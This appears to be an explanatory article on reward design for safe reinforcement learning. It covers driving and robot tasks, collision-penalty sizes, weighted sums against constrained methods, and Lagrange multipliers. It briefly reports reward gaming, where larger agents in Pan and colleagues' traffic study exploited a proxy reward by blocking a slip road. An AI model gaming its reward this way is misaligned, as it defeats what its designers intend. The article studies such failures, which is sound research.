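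Driving failed in the opposite way, with TLTL agents safe in only 38% of episodes. Masking could explain this too. Early in training, an agent that has driven 5% of the lap has a target margin near −0.95, while brushing a wall produces a negative margin much closer to zero. Until the car can nearly finish the lap, the target margin is the lowest, so collisions don't affect the reward. Berducci and colleagues describe both agents that rush unsafely towards the target and agents so cautious that they never complete the task.

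But TLTL also gives its score only once per episode, so the agent has to work out which of several hundred steps were responsible. That would hinder learning even without masking. BHNR gives more frequent feedback and did worse on safety in every task, which suggests that delayed feedback is not the only problem, though BHNR also differs from TLTL in other ways. Isolating masking would require training agents on the lowest margin and on a mean-based score with everything else unchanged, which this experiment did not do.

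### Where the weighted sums failed

The two weighted sums did about as well as HPRS on the cart-pole, the lunar lander and the solo drive, at least in reaching the target safely. Both did badly on the walkers, with almost identical scores of 40% and 43% on flat ground and 3% each on the hardcore course. Berducci and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the choice of weights, but the walker results do not show this, because the two sets of weights scored so similarly. Both sets may have been poor choices, or the learner may have failed for some other reason.

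The ant is better evidence that weights matter. It reached the goal safely in 73% of episodes with equal weights, but in only 7% with halving weights. Halving gives safety twice the weight of the target, where equal weights treat them the same. It also doubles the target's weight relative to comfort, so the drop is more likely due to the extra emphasis on safety. The ants trained with halving weights were safer, at 94% against 85%, but they rarely reached the goal.

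The halving weights also don't rank safety above the target and the target above comfort as classes, because each requirement has its own weight and there are more comfort rules than safety rules. The humanoid has one safety rule with a weight of 1, one target with a weight of 0.5, and five comfort rules with a total weight of 1.25. A humanoid that stands still can satisfy the comfort rules on effort, posture and joint limits, which together weigh 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the target. The humanoids trained on either sum stayed up in most episodes but never reached the goal. The article doesn't describe what they did instead, but standing still would be consistent with the weights and with the standing humanoids that Mania and colleagues found.

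A sum can in fact express the ranking. To grade the agents during training, Berducci and colleagues use

F = safety + ½ × target + ¼ × average comfort

Safety and the target are each scored 1 or 0 for the whole episode, and comfort is the average share of steps on which the comfort rules hold. Meeting all the safety rules adds 1, reaching the target adds 0.5, and perfect comfort adds 0.25, so safety outweighs the other two combined. These weights are the same as in the halving sum. The ranking holds here because the comfort rules share a single weight of ¼ and partial success on a higher goal earns no credit. Used as a reward, F would give an untrained agent little guidance, since a car that completes 90% of a lap gets the same target score as one that never starts.

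Berducci and colleagues state that HPRS comes within 5% of the best reward on every task. This holds for a third measure, the success rate weighted by comfort, where HPRS is never more than three points below the best. It does not hold for safety and target alone, where the hand-made reward beat HPRS by 99% to 74% on the humanoid. HPRS leads on the comfort-weighted measure for that task, 28% to 23%, because its successful walks were more comfortable. But the stated ranking puts the target before comfort, so the hand-made reward did better on the humanoid.

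### Training with and without the comfort rules

To see whether the comfort rules, which rank lowest, had any effect, Berducci and colleagues trained a second set of HPRS agents without them. They then measured the share of steps on which each rule held. The table covers about half of the 29 comfort rules.

| Task and comfort rule | Trained with comfort rules | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: body angle | 80% | 33% |
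| Walker, hardcore: body angle | 70% | 29% |
| Driving: near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Driving: above minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Driving: below maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Driving: gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
| Driving: smooth commands | 70% | 32% |
| Following: not too close | 55% | 85% |
| Following: not too far behind | 90% | 61% |
| Following: smooth commands | 78% | 41% |
| Ant: low effort | 59% | 2% |
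| Ant: joints within limits | 55% | 1% |
| Ant: forward speed | 0% | 4% |
| Humanoid: low effort | 76% | 42% |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 1% | 0% |

Of the 29 rules, 23 held more often with comfort in the reward, four held less often and two did not change. Some of the gains are tiny, but effort, smoothness and body angle improved a lot. So the comfort rules were not masked, even though a perfectly trained agent could ignore them under the theorem. The reason may be the 1% of the potential that remains after discounting, or the shaping may have led the agents to comfortable behavior that the reward gave them no incentive to change.

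Two of the four losses come from rules that limit the same quantity from both sides. The racing car was usually too fast without the comfort rules and often too slow with them. It can't be both at once, so adding the percentages for the two speed limits and subtracting 100 gives the time spent in the desired range: 48 + 99 − 100 = 47% with the comfort rules and 89 + 36 − 100 = 25% without. Speed therefore improved overall. The car's following distance was in the desired range about as often with the rules (45% of steps) as without (46%), but the car went from falling too far behind to driving too close, which is doubtful as a way to make passengers more comfortable.

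The ant and the humanoid almost never reached the desired forward speed in either version. Another comfort rule may have outweighed this one, since moving slowly saves effort, or the desired speed may have been too high for these agents. The cart-pole's balance rule held on almost every step in both versions, which is surprising because the task forces the cart to tip the pole.

The published comparison gives only comfort scores, so it does not show whether meeting the comfort requirements reduced safety or task completion. Its figures also sometimes disagree with the main results. In the main test, the HPRS walkers on flat ground succeeded in 96% of episodes, and weighting by comfort reduced this to 48%, which implies that the comfort rules held about half the time. In the comparison, the same four rules held on 93% of steps on average. The article does not explain the difference, so it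 is safest to read the two sets of results separately.

### From simulation to small cars, and to more rules

Berducci and colleagues also ran HPRS driving policies on physical one-tenth-scale cars. They varied the simulated steering, speed and sensor noise during training to help the policy tolerate differences between the simulator and the hardware. One car completed a lap of a narrow indoor track, and another followed a leading car at a comfortable distance. Smooth commands probably mattered here, because real motors cannot follow the rapid switching that a simulator permits. The researchers report these runs as demonstrations, without success rates or a comparison with policies trained on other rewards.

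The paper notes that the method's continuous scores have to change gradually as the robot gets closer to meeting a rule, which may not happen in systems with sudden jumps. The competing methods also had to be rebuilt for current software, and full reproducibility could not be guaranteed without a common framework. This matters most for TLTL and BHNR, whose results were so poor that it would be hard to tell whether the rebuilt versions or the methods themselves were at fault.

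The largest task had seven requirements, whereas Berducci and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 rules for real autonomous driving. They regard large numbers of conflicting requirements as an open problem. HPRS ranks classes of rules, not individual rules, so five conflicting comfort rules are still added together with equal weights, and the following distance suggests what can result.

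## How large a collision penalty should be in driving rewards

If safety strictly outranks every other goal, a car does best by staying parked, because every drive carries some risk of a crash. People accept a little of that risk in return for getting somewhere. The collision penalty in a summed reward also sets how much crash risk is worth taking for a given amount of progress, whether or not the designer has worked out that tradeoff.

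In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out how large the collision penalty should be in published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox and colleagues compare three drives. The car reaches its destination in the first, drives well until it crashes halfway in the second, and never moves in the third. Hardly anyone would choose the certain crash over the parked car. Yet of the nine rewards for which they could estimate all three returns, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

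One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, they estimate 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. The agent still has a reason to avoid crashes, because a crash ends the episode and forfeits the points for the rest of the route, but it scores higher by crashing on every trip than by staying parked.

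The other two rewards put the three drives in the right order, so the next step is to ask how often a car may crash before it would do better not to drive. Let G be the return of a drive and p the share of drives that succeed. The indifference point is the p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, and the crashed car covers half the route. The distance driven per collision is therefore

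[p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length

Knox and colleagues apply this to a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a path of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, and the episode ends after 20 seconds.

- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
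- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- A car that never moves loses 0.01 points for 100 steps and returns −1.

The break-even success probability is therefore p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. This is equivalent to one collision every 0.11 kilometres. A car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by waiting.

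The effect of a collision penalty ten times the size of the arrival bonus also depends on the penalty for waiting. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for intersections where the view was blocked. If everything else stays the same, waiting the full time now loses 3 points, and driving scores better than waiting if there are at least about two successes per crash. A designer who extends the time limit can therefore make the reward favor riskier driving without changing the collision penalty.

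### The human comparison

The strictest of the nine rewards belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds that Cai and colleagues published in 2019. Its indifference point is one collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The article prints the return of the crash as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to the published result.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far people in the United States drive per police-reported collision. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most often, the figure is about 75,000 kilometres. They multiplied that group's risk by 37 to get a rough estimate for drunk drivers of the same age, about 2,000 kilometres per collision. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashes as often as these drunk teenagers would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward,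 the same is true of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as they do.

The comparison is rough. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The human figures omit unreported collisions and cover all kinds of roads, whereas a car in a crowd or at an intersection has far more to hit per kilometre. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

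The test also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Under both of the rewards above, a car that crashes less still scores higher if nothing else changes, but safety and speed can conflict. In the intersection reward, each second saved adds 0.05 points, and a crash lowers the score by 10.9 points compared with a successful crossing. A car that is one second faster on every crossing therefore scores higher as long as it adds fewer than one crash per 218 crossings. Few people would accept that trade, but perfect optimisation of this reward would produce it, so progress masks safety at the optimum.

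### Raising the penalty

Suppose a designer wants the intersection reward to meet the drunk teenager's standard of one crash per 2,000 kilometres, or 100,000 crossings. The designer then has to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. Suppose the designer also adds a comfort term worth 0.1 points for a smooth crossing, the same reward as for saving two seconds.

| | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 180,000 |
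|---|---|---|
| Successful crossings per crash at which driving and waiting score the same | 5 | 100,000 |
| Added crash risk that cancels a second saved | 1 in 218 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Added crash risk that cancels the comfort gain | 1 in 109 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Crossings per policy to detect the comfort gain | 1 | about 260 million |

The last row repeats the crude comparison used for the two cars in the first section and assumes that both policies crash once in 100,000 crossings. The higher penalty sets a trade-off between comfort and safety that is much easier to defend, but it hides the comfort gain from the learner, as happened with the two cars.

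A large collision penalty discourages the car from moving. Early in training, a car that crashes on half its crossings can expect about −90,000 points per attempt, compared with −1 for waiting. Waiting is the better choice for a car that drives this badly, but a car that waits never learns to drive well. It would have to crash on fewer than one in 100,000 crossings before driving scored better than waiting.

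Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this objection. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They argue that the true reward describes the task and should not depend on the current policy's skill, so any easing of the penalty early in training should be temporary and kept separate from the true reward. They did not test raising the penalty gradually. Doing so might also improve comfort, if the car learned to drive smoothly while the penalty was small and continued to do so afterwards.

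Designers seem to choose penalties that suit the learning agent. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward's weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Trial and error favours lenient penalties because an agent that refuses to move is an obvious failure, while an exchange rate of one crash per 218 crossings is hard to notice without calculating it.

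Many designers also add reward terms for habits that usually go with good driving. Knox and colleagues found such terms in at least 13 of the 19 papers, including penalties for changing lanes and for straying from the lane centre. A lane-change penalty can make a ride calmer, but it also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. If the collision penalty is low, a minor term like this can make the car less safe.

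### The right terms with the wrong weights

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what they call misweighting, where a reward contains the right goals but gives one of them too little weight. They trained each agent on a flawed "proxy" reward and then scored it on the "true" reward, which stands for what the designer wants. To see whether more capable agents do more damage, they varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

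Four of their nine flawed rewards were misweightings:

| Simulation | What the true reward asks for | What the proxy underweights | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration | No |
| Road traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | A balance of health, economic and political costs | Health | No |
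| Riverraid, an Atari game | Staying alive while moving smoothly | Smooth movement | No |

The "no" for Riverraid is incomplete. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on this proxy for longer, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The "no" for acceleration is also doubtful. One of the researchers compared the true rewards of trained policies and labelled each policy acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. In the two traffic misweightings, the researcher labelled 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies problematic.

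Still, a wrong weight often did little harm, at least over the range of networks tested. The other five proxies measured something different from what the designer wanted or measured it in only part of the simulation, and four of them lowered the true reward. In the best-known case, one of these five, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, and the larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so it would not slow highway traffic. Changing the weight on average speed would not have let that car merge.

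The lane-change result shows that testing a reward on a small network can be misleading. A weight can seem adequate because the agent isn't yet good enough to exploit it. With a stronger agent, behavior can change abruptly, without any earlier trend to predict it. Agents also gave up true reward for proxy reward even though the two were strongly correlated in most of the simulations.

The effect of capability also helps distinguish the forms of masking. If agents meet a requirement less well as they get better at maximising the reward, it is probably masked at the optimum, but if they meet it better, it was probably masked in learning.

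### CaRL: a crash ends the route

In later work, more computing power exposed a different kind of flaw in driving rewards. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) started from Roach, a popular learned planner for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for driving at a desired speed, staying near a desired position and pointing in the right direction. Hand-written rules determine what is desired at each moment.

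This reward sometimes taught the car to wait at green lights. A car standing at a red light is at the desired speed, so it collects points at every step. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than green, so a car that sits through the green phase soon collects points for the next red one. In many training runs the car eventually unlearned this, but the trained cars still slowed down as they approached green lights.

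Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward that has only one source of points:

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (product of the soft penalty factors) − T

Each soft factor is 1 while the car respects a condition such as the speed limit and below 1 otherwise. A serious infraction such as a collision ends the episode. T is a further penalty at the end of the episode, equal to 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 otherwise.

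The researchers then changed the mini-batch size, the number of simulator steps the algorithm averages over for each update. They measured the result with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
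| Roach's sum | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batch, the Roach agent got stuck standing still on many routes. A stationary car scores well on position and direction and loses reward only for speed, so these secondary terms masked the main goal of driving. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but not to steer.

Averaging over more data would have helped with the two cars, but here it made things worse, so noise was not the obstacle. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the noise in small batches had actually been helping the agent escape bad habits. Fewer updates may also be part of the explanation, because a batch four times as large meant a quarter as many updates if the total amount of driving stayed the same. But CaRL's agents faced the same handicap and gained 17 points.

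The reward still worked with large batches, so the researchers could spread training over many simulators. They increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the batch size from 1,024 to 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. That was 42 points above Roach and 57 above Think2Drive, another learned planner. A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, scored 73, but it is given the type of each hazard in advance. On nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles followed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. Both were the best results for a learned planner. All of these planners received exact information about their surroundings rather than camera images.

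CaRL's reward would fail Knox and colleagues' first test. If we leave out discounting and soft penalties, staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 100 and crashing halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that a beginner would not lose points by starting to drive. The reward therefore favors ease of learning, much as the older ones did. Its advantage is that progress and safety barely conflict. A slower car still collects 100 points for completing the route, apart from the effects of discounting and any time limit, so it gains little by taking risks to save a few seconds.

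Comfort is one of the soft factors, which Jaeger and colleagues require to stay above zero because a policy early in training inevitably drives jerkily and would otherwise earn nothing for making progress. Since the factor multiplies progress, jerky driving removes a share of the reward for each stretch of road, no matter how rarely the car crashes. A stationary car makes no progress to multiply, so a soft penalty can last for several steps, which lets it penalize actions taken at a standstill.

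This keeps comfort visible but gives it a lot of weight relative to safety. Suppose the comfort factor is 0.9 whenever the ride is rough. A rough but safe car earns 90 points. A smooth car that crashes halfway through a fraction q of its trips earns 100 − 51q on average, so it outscores the rough car until its crash rate reaches almost 20%. A larger T would correct this trade-off, but it would bring back the beginner's reluctance to drive.

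### Trucks that learn a range of priorities

Another way to choose weights is to put a price on everything. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward in money and point out that governments already price small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, use euros for a simulated 44-tonne electric truck on three kilometres of highway. Their reward has three separate parts:

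- Safety is +4.41 for arriving, which is the revenue from the trip, and −1,000 for a collision.
- Driver cost is 50 euros per hour.
- Energy cost is 0.50 euros per kilowatt-hour.

The 1,000 euros is the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays, so it leaves out most of the harm to anyone else. Even so, it makes this reward much stricter than the nine older ones. At the best constant speed, a trip costs 3.68 euros and leaves a profit of 0.73. A truck that stands still until the time limit of about 200 seconds loses 2.78 euros in driver's wages. With all three parts weighted equally, the indifference point between driving and standing still is about 285 successful trips per crash, or one collision every 855 kilometres. If the truck could stay in the depot with no driver to pay, it would be one collision every 4,100 kilometres or so.

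Pathare and colleagues, like Nauman and colleagues, trained a single network that receives the weights as an input. They then tried 500 evenly spaced sets of weights, discarded every policy that crashed during testing, and kept the Pareto front for energy cost and driver cost.

| Traffic | Policies on the front | Always arrive | Never arrive | Energy cost if always arriving (euros) | Driver cost if always arriving (euros) |
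|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 2 | 1.63 to 2.35 | 2.20 to 1.80 |
| Medium | 22 | 11 | 1 | 1.78 to 2.16 | 2.15 to 1.85 |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 | 3 | 1.63 to 1.84 | 2.17 to 1.95 |

On an empty road, speeding up from 19 to 23 metres per second saves 0.40 euros in wages but adds 0.72 euros in energy costs. The cheapest policy whose trucks always arrive costs 3.74 euros in total, close to the calculated optimum of 3.68.

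The trucks at the other end of the front crawl at about 2 metres per second or less and never arrive. They use almost no energy, and the time limit caps their driver cost at about 2.80 euros, so on costs alone they beat every truck that delivers its load. The reward for arriving is part of the safety score, so reducing the weight on safety also reduces the incentive to arrive. This can explain the crawling without an excessive collision penalty. On the empty road, if driver cost has no weight, crawling scores higher than the slowest successful policy when energy has more than three quarters of the total weight.

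Pathare and colleagues do not label the policies by weight, so the front does not show how much efficiency survives when safety has most of the weight. The euro figures give some idea. If safety has a weight of 0.9 and the two costs have 0.05 each, the cheapest successful policy on the empty road beats the fastest by about 0.02 points, and one added crash in 44,000 trips would cancel the difference. The network predicts each part of the return separately, so it can learn a manoeuvre's energy cost without the scatter from crashes. But the algorithm multiplies the three advantages by their weights and adds them before it updates the policy, and the crashes can then hide the savings again.

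The evidence that these policies are safe is weak. Pathare and colleagues tested each one on five trips, and a truck that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing five trips without a crash. Checking whether a policy meets a standard of one collision per 855 kilometres would take hundreds of trips.

The collision penalty worked alongside a fixed set of rules that checked the gaps to nearby vehicles and removed any unsafe lane change from the truck's options before the network chose. With this filter switched off, fewer collision-free policies remained on the front, and those that usually reached the destination had higher costs.

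## Experiments that take safety out of the sum

The trucks' lane-change filter kept one part of safety outside the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning does this for a whole requirement. The designer takes collisions out of the reward, counts them as a separate cost and sets a limit on that cost:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R its expected return from the task, J_C its expected cost per episode and d the limit. If there are several requirements, each has its own cost and limit.

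OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced test environments for such methods, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine during training until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), points out that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. A limit avoids that calculation because it is stated in the units the designer cares about.

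### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to train under a limit is a Lagrangian method. It gives the cost a weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, and repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on reward − λ × cost.
2. Measure the average cost of the current policy over a batch of recent experience.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (measured cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The constant η sets how fast λ moves.

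So λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy stays within it. The designer no longer chooses a weight for safety, but the learner still maximises a weighted sum at any moment, so a large λ can mask the other goals just as a large fixed penalty can.

Suppose a car earns 10 points for arriving and 0.6 for a smooth ride, and the limit is one crash per hundred drives. The penalty for a crash, λ, starts at 100 points, and each update changes it by 10 points for each percentage point between the measured crash rate and the limit. While the car crashes on 5% of its drives, λ rises by 40 points per update and reaches 220 after three. Leaving comfort aside, a drive then scores 9.5 − 11 = −1.5 points on average and a parked car scores zero, so the penalty has masked the task of arriving.

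If the car keeps driving just as badly, λ reaches 900 after 20 updates. If the car then learns to drive more safely and crashes on only 0.5% of drives, it is well within the limit, but λ falls by only 5 points per update. If smooth driving adds 0.1 percentage points of crash risk, as in the first section's example, it raises the total reward only when λ is below 600. Comfort therefore stays masked for another 60 updates, three times as long as the violations lasted.

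The slow recovery follows from the update rule. A crash rate can be up to 99 percentage points above this limit but never more than one point below it, so λ can rise by up to 990 in one update but fall by at most 10. A stricter limit makes this more lopsided, and with a limit of zero, λ can never fall.

Strict limits also make λ erratic. If the limit is one crash per 100,000 drives and each update uses a batch of 1,000 drives, a car exactly at the limit will have no crashes in 99% of batches. In the other 1%, the measured crash rate will be at least 100 times the limit. Larger batches make λ steadier but delay its updates.

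The constraint allows any crash rate up to the limit. Once the car is safely below the limit and λ has reached zero, further gains in safety earn nothing, and the car will take more risks if that gets it more reward. A designer who wants fewer than one crash per hundred drives, when this is possible without making the car perform worse in other ways, has to specify that separately, for instance with a small fixed penalty for crashes in the reward.

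### What Safety Gym compared

Safety Gym has 18 environments, which combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are a point-like one, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged walker, and each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through clutter. The layout changes at random every episode so that the robot cannot memorise a route. Running into clutter adds to a cost that the environment reports separately from the reward.

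Ray and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both, and with Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. The standard agents often hit the clutter while pursuing reward, so learning to do the task well did not make them safe. The Lagrangian versions did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, which surprised the researchers because an earlier study had found the opposite.

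The standard agents had no safety term in their reward. Comparing them with constrained agents shows that safety and task success conflict in these environments, but not whether a constraint works better than a well-chosen fixed penalty.

Choosing the cost limit was also a problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), earlier work on Safety Gym allowed a cost of 25. On the box-pushing tasks, existing methods tended either to hit obstacles or to get stuck and never finish. The paper evaluated its agents with a limit of zero, which is easier to defend for a robot among people, but with that limit a plain multiplier can only increase.

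### Two successes in 49 runs, none in 343

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tests fixed weights more directly, with a focus on computer-controlled characters for video games. The agent had to walk to a goal in a small arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

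They first tried to get this behaviour from an ordinary sum, subtracting a penalty at each step where the agent broke a rule. They tested seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it, in every combination.

| Requirements besides the goal | Training runs | Runs that met them all and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
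| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking, so every penalty size was enough to enforce that rule, and penalties up to twice the main reward's scale did not disrupt the task. Lava lies in the way, so avoiding it competes with reaching the goal. Two runs with lava succeeded. One penalty was 20 times the other in the first run and four times the other in the second.

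Some of the agents that failed ignored a rule, and others kept the rules but performed poorly on the task. The 343 runs covered only a coarse grid, though, so the right combination may lie between the values tried. Each run also stopped after three million steps, whereas Roy and colleagues gave their constrained agents ten million when they imposed five requirements at once, so the zero successes are not directly comparable with the constrained results. The experiment does show how quickly trial and error grows, since each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

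The constrained version assigns a cost of 1 to every step where the agent breaks a rule and 0 to every other step. The average cost is the share of steps on which the agent breaks the rule, so "stay out of lava 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01. This makes limits much easier to choose, because a share of steps has a meaning before any training. With arbitrary costs, researchers have sometimes had to train an unconstrained agent first to see what range to expect. However, a brief touch of lava counts the same as a step in the deepest part of the pool.

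### Five limits at once

The constrained agent had little trouble with any of five requirements, including a speed limit and a limit on jumping, when each was imposed alone. With all five imposed together, it learned to satisfy them but never reached the goal. It had found a trivial behaviour and could hardly move to a better one without breaking a requirement along the way.

Part of the reason lies in how Roy and colleagues kept the multipliers stable. An ordinary multiplier grows for as long as its limit is broken. To see what this does, they gave an agent a requirement it could not meet, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors blew up, and performance collapsed. They therefore rescaled the weights so that they always add up to 1:

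λ_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The algorithm adjusts z_k instead of λ_k, keeps a₀ fixed, and gives the task the remaining weight. With this change, the agent with the impossible requirement stayed stable.

But the weight left for the task can be tiny. If a₀ is 0 and all five z values have risen to 3, it is about 0.01. The agent then trains almost entirely on the constraints, which mask the main goal until the agent satisfies them.

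Roy and colleagues fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While it fell short of that rate, a multiplier for success grew alongside the other five. The agent eventually met every requirement and did the task. It learned much faster when they also used the success multiplier as the weight on the main reward, which gives feedback on the way to the goal as well as on arrival. In the example above, a sixth z value of 3 would raise the weight on the main reward from 0.01 to about 0.17.

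The same method, with four requirements besides success, also worked in a much larger game world with buildings, hills and jump-pads, after up to 50 million steps. There the designers required success in only 80% of episodes. The other constraints quickly dominate again if this target is too low, and the multiplier on success keeps rising if the agent can't reach it.

### Fixed and learned weights on real roads

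Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared fixed weights with multipliers on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. They started from a three-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text and trained it to plan a car's path, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The three safety rules were to cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. A fourth score combined progress, comfort and similar goals.

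One version gave all four a fixed weight of 0.25. Another used weights the researchers tuned after seeing where the imitation-trained model went wrong, with 0.8 on the drivable area and 0.05 on the combined score. The third version set a target of 99% for each safety rule and used multipliers to set the weights. The table gives results on real scenes chosen for their difficulty.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
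|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Learned multipliers | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With equal weights, safety made up three quarters of the total, but the model improved on progress by getting worse on all three safety rules. Even with a weight of 0.8, the car left the drivable area slightly more often than it did with the imitation-trained model. The multipliers did much better on that rule but reduced progress somewhat. Comfort stayed between 97% and 98% in every version.

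Unlike fixed weights, the weights here also changed during training. The car first learned to stay on the drivable area. Later its collision record worsened, and the collision multiplier rose sharply. But the finished model still missed the 99% target for collisions and the drivable area on these test scenes. Including a limit in the training objective does not guarantee that the learned policy will meet it on roads it has not seen.

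The results also depend on how the algorithm rescales its scores. In the runs above, Girgis and colleagues rescaled each term separately before applying the multipliers. When they added the terms first and rescaled the total, the drivable-area rule ended up with nearly all the weight, but compliance reached only 88.7%, and progress kept rising for much of training. Dividing the total by its spread changes the effective weight of every term whenever one multiplier changes, so the multipliers become somewhat less effective.

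### When two safety rules compete

A separate policy can also handle safety. In an existing method called Recovery RL, one policy pursues the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high, so the task reward can't outweigh safety. If there are two kinds of danger, however, the recovery policy has to balance them, and one can mask the other.

*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) reports this with the simulated Ant robot, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. The recovery policy ignored the obstacles when avoiding collapse had a high weight, but when the weight was low, the ant tended to avoid collisions by collapsing in front of obstacles.

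Their remedy, Objective Suppression, adjusts the weights to the situation. For each danger, a critic predicts the discounted future cost, Q_i. The method multiplies the task's contribution to the policy update by

exp[−κ × (Q₁ + … + Q_n)]

so the task counts fully when there is no predicted danger and fades as danger grows. With a total predicted cost of 0.5, the factor is 0.61 at κ = 1 and 0.22 at κ = 3. Each danger's own contribution grows with the square of its predicted cost, so at equal weights a value of 0.4 counts 16 times as much as one of 0.1. An ant about to hit something trains mainly on avoiding obstacles, and one that is losing its footing trains mainly on staying up.

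Zhou and colleagues combined this with Recovery RL and compared the combination with Recovery RL alone and with a tuned weighted sum. Their second task was driving in the CARLA simulator.

| Method | Ant: reward | Ant: collisions | Ant: collapses | Driving: reward | Driving: collisions | Driving: out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
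| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| With suppression | 1,215 (κ = 3) | 4.4 | 0.43 | 83 | 0.08 | 13.0 |

On the ant, suppression cut collisions by a third and reward by 5%, and barely changed collapses. Lowering κ to 1 reduced collisions further, to 2.9, but collapses rose to 0.54. Results varied enough between runs that this rise may be chance. If the rise is real, there is still a trade-off between avoiding collisions and avoiding collapses, but a weaker one.

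In driving, the method cut collisions and lane departures by more than 60% compared with Recovery RL. Reward fell by a third, from 125 to 83, although Zhou and colleagues call the loss small. The reward of 83 was about half of what the weighted sum achieved. This trade-off may be sensible for a car. The averages come from only three training runs per method, and the standard deviation of Recovery RL's reward was 50 points.

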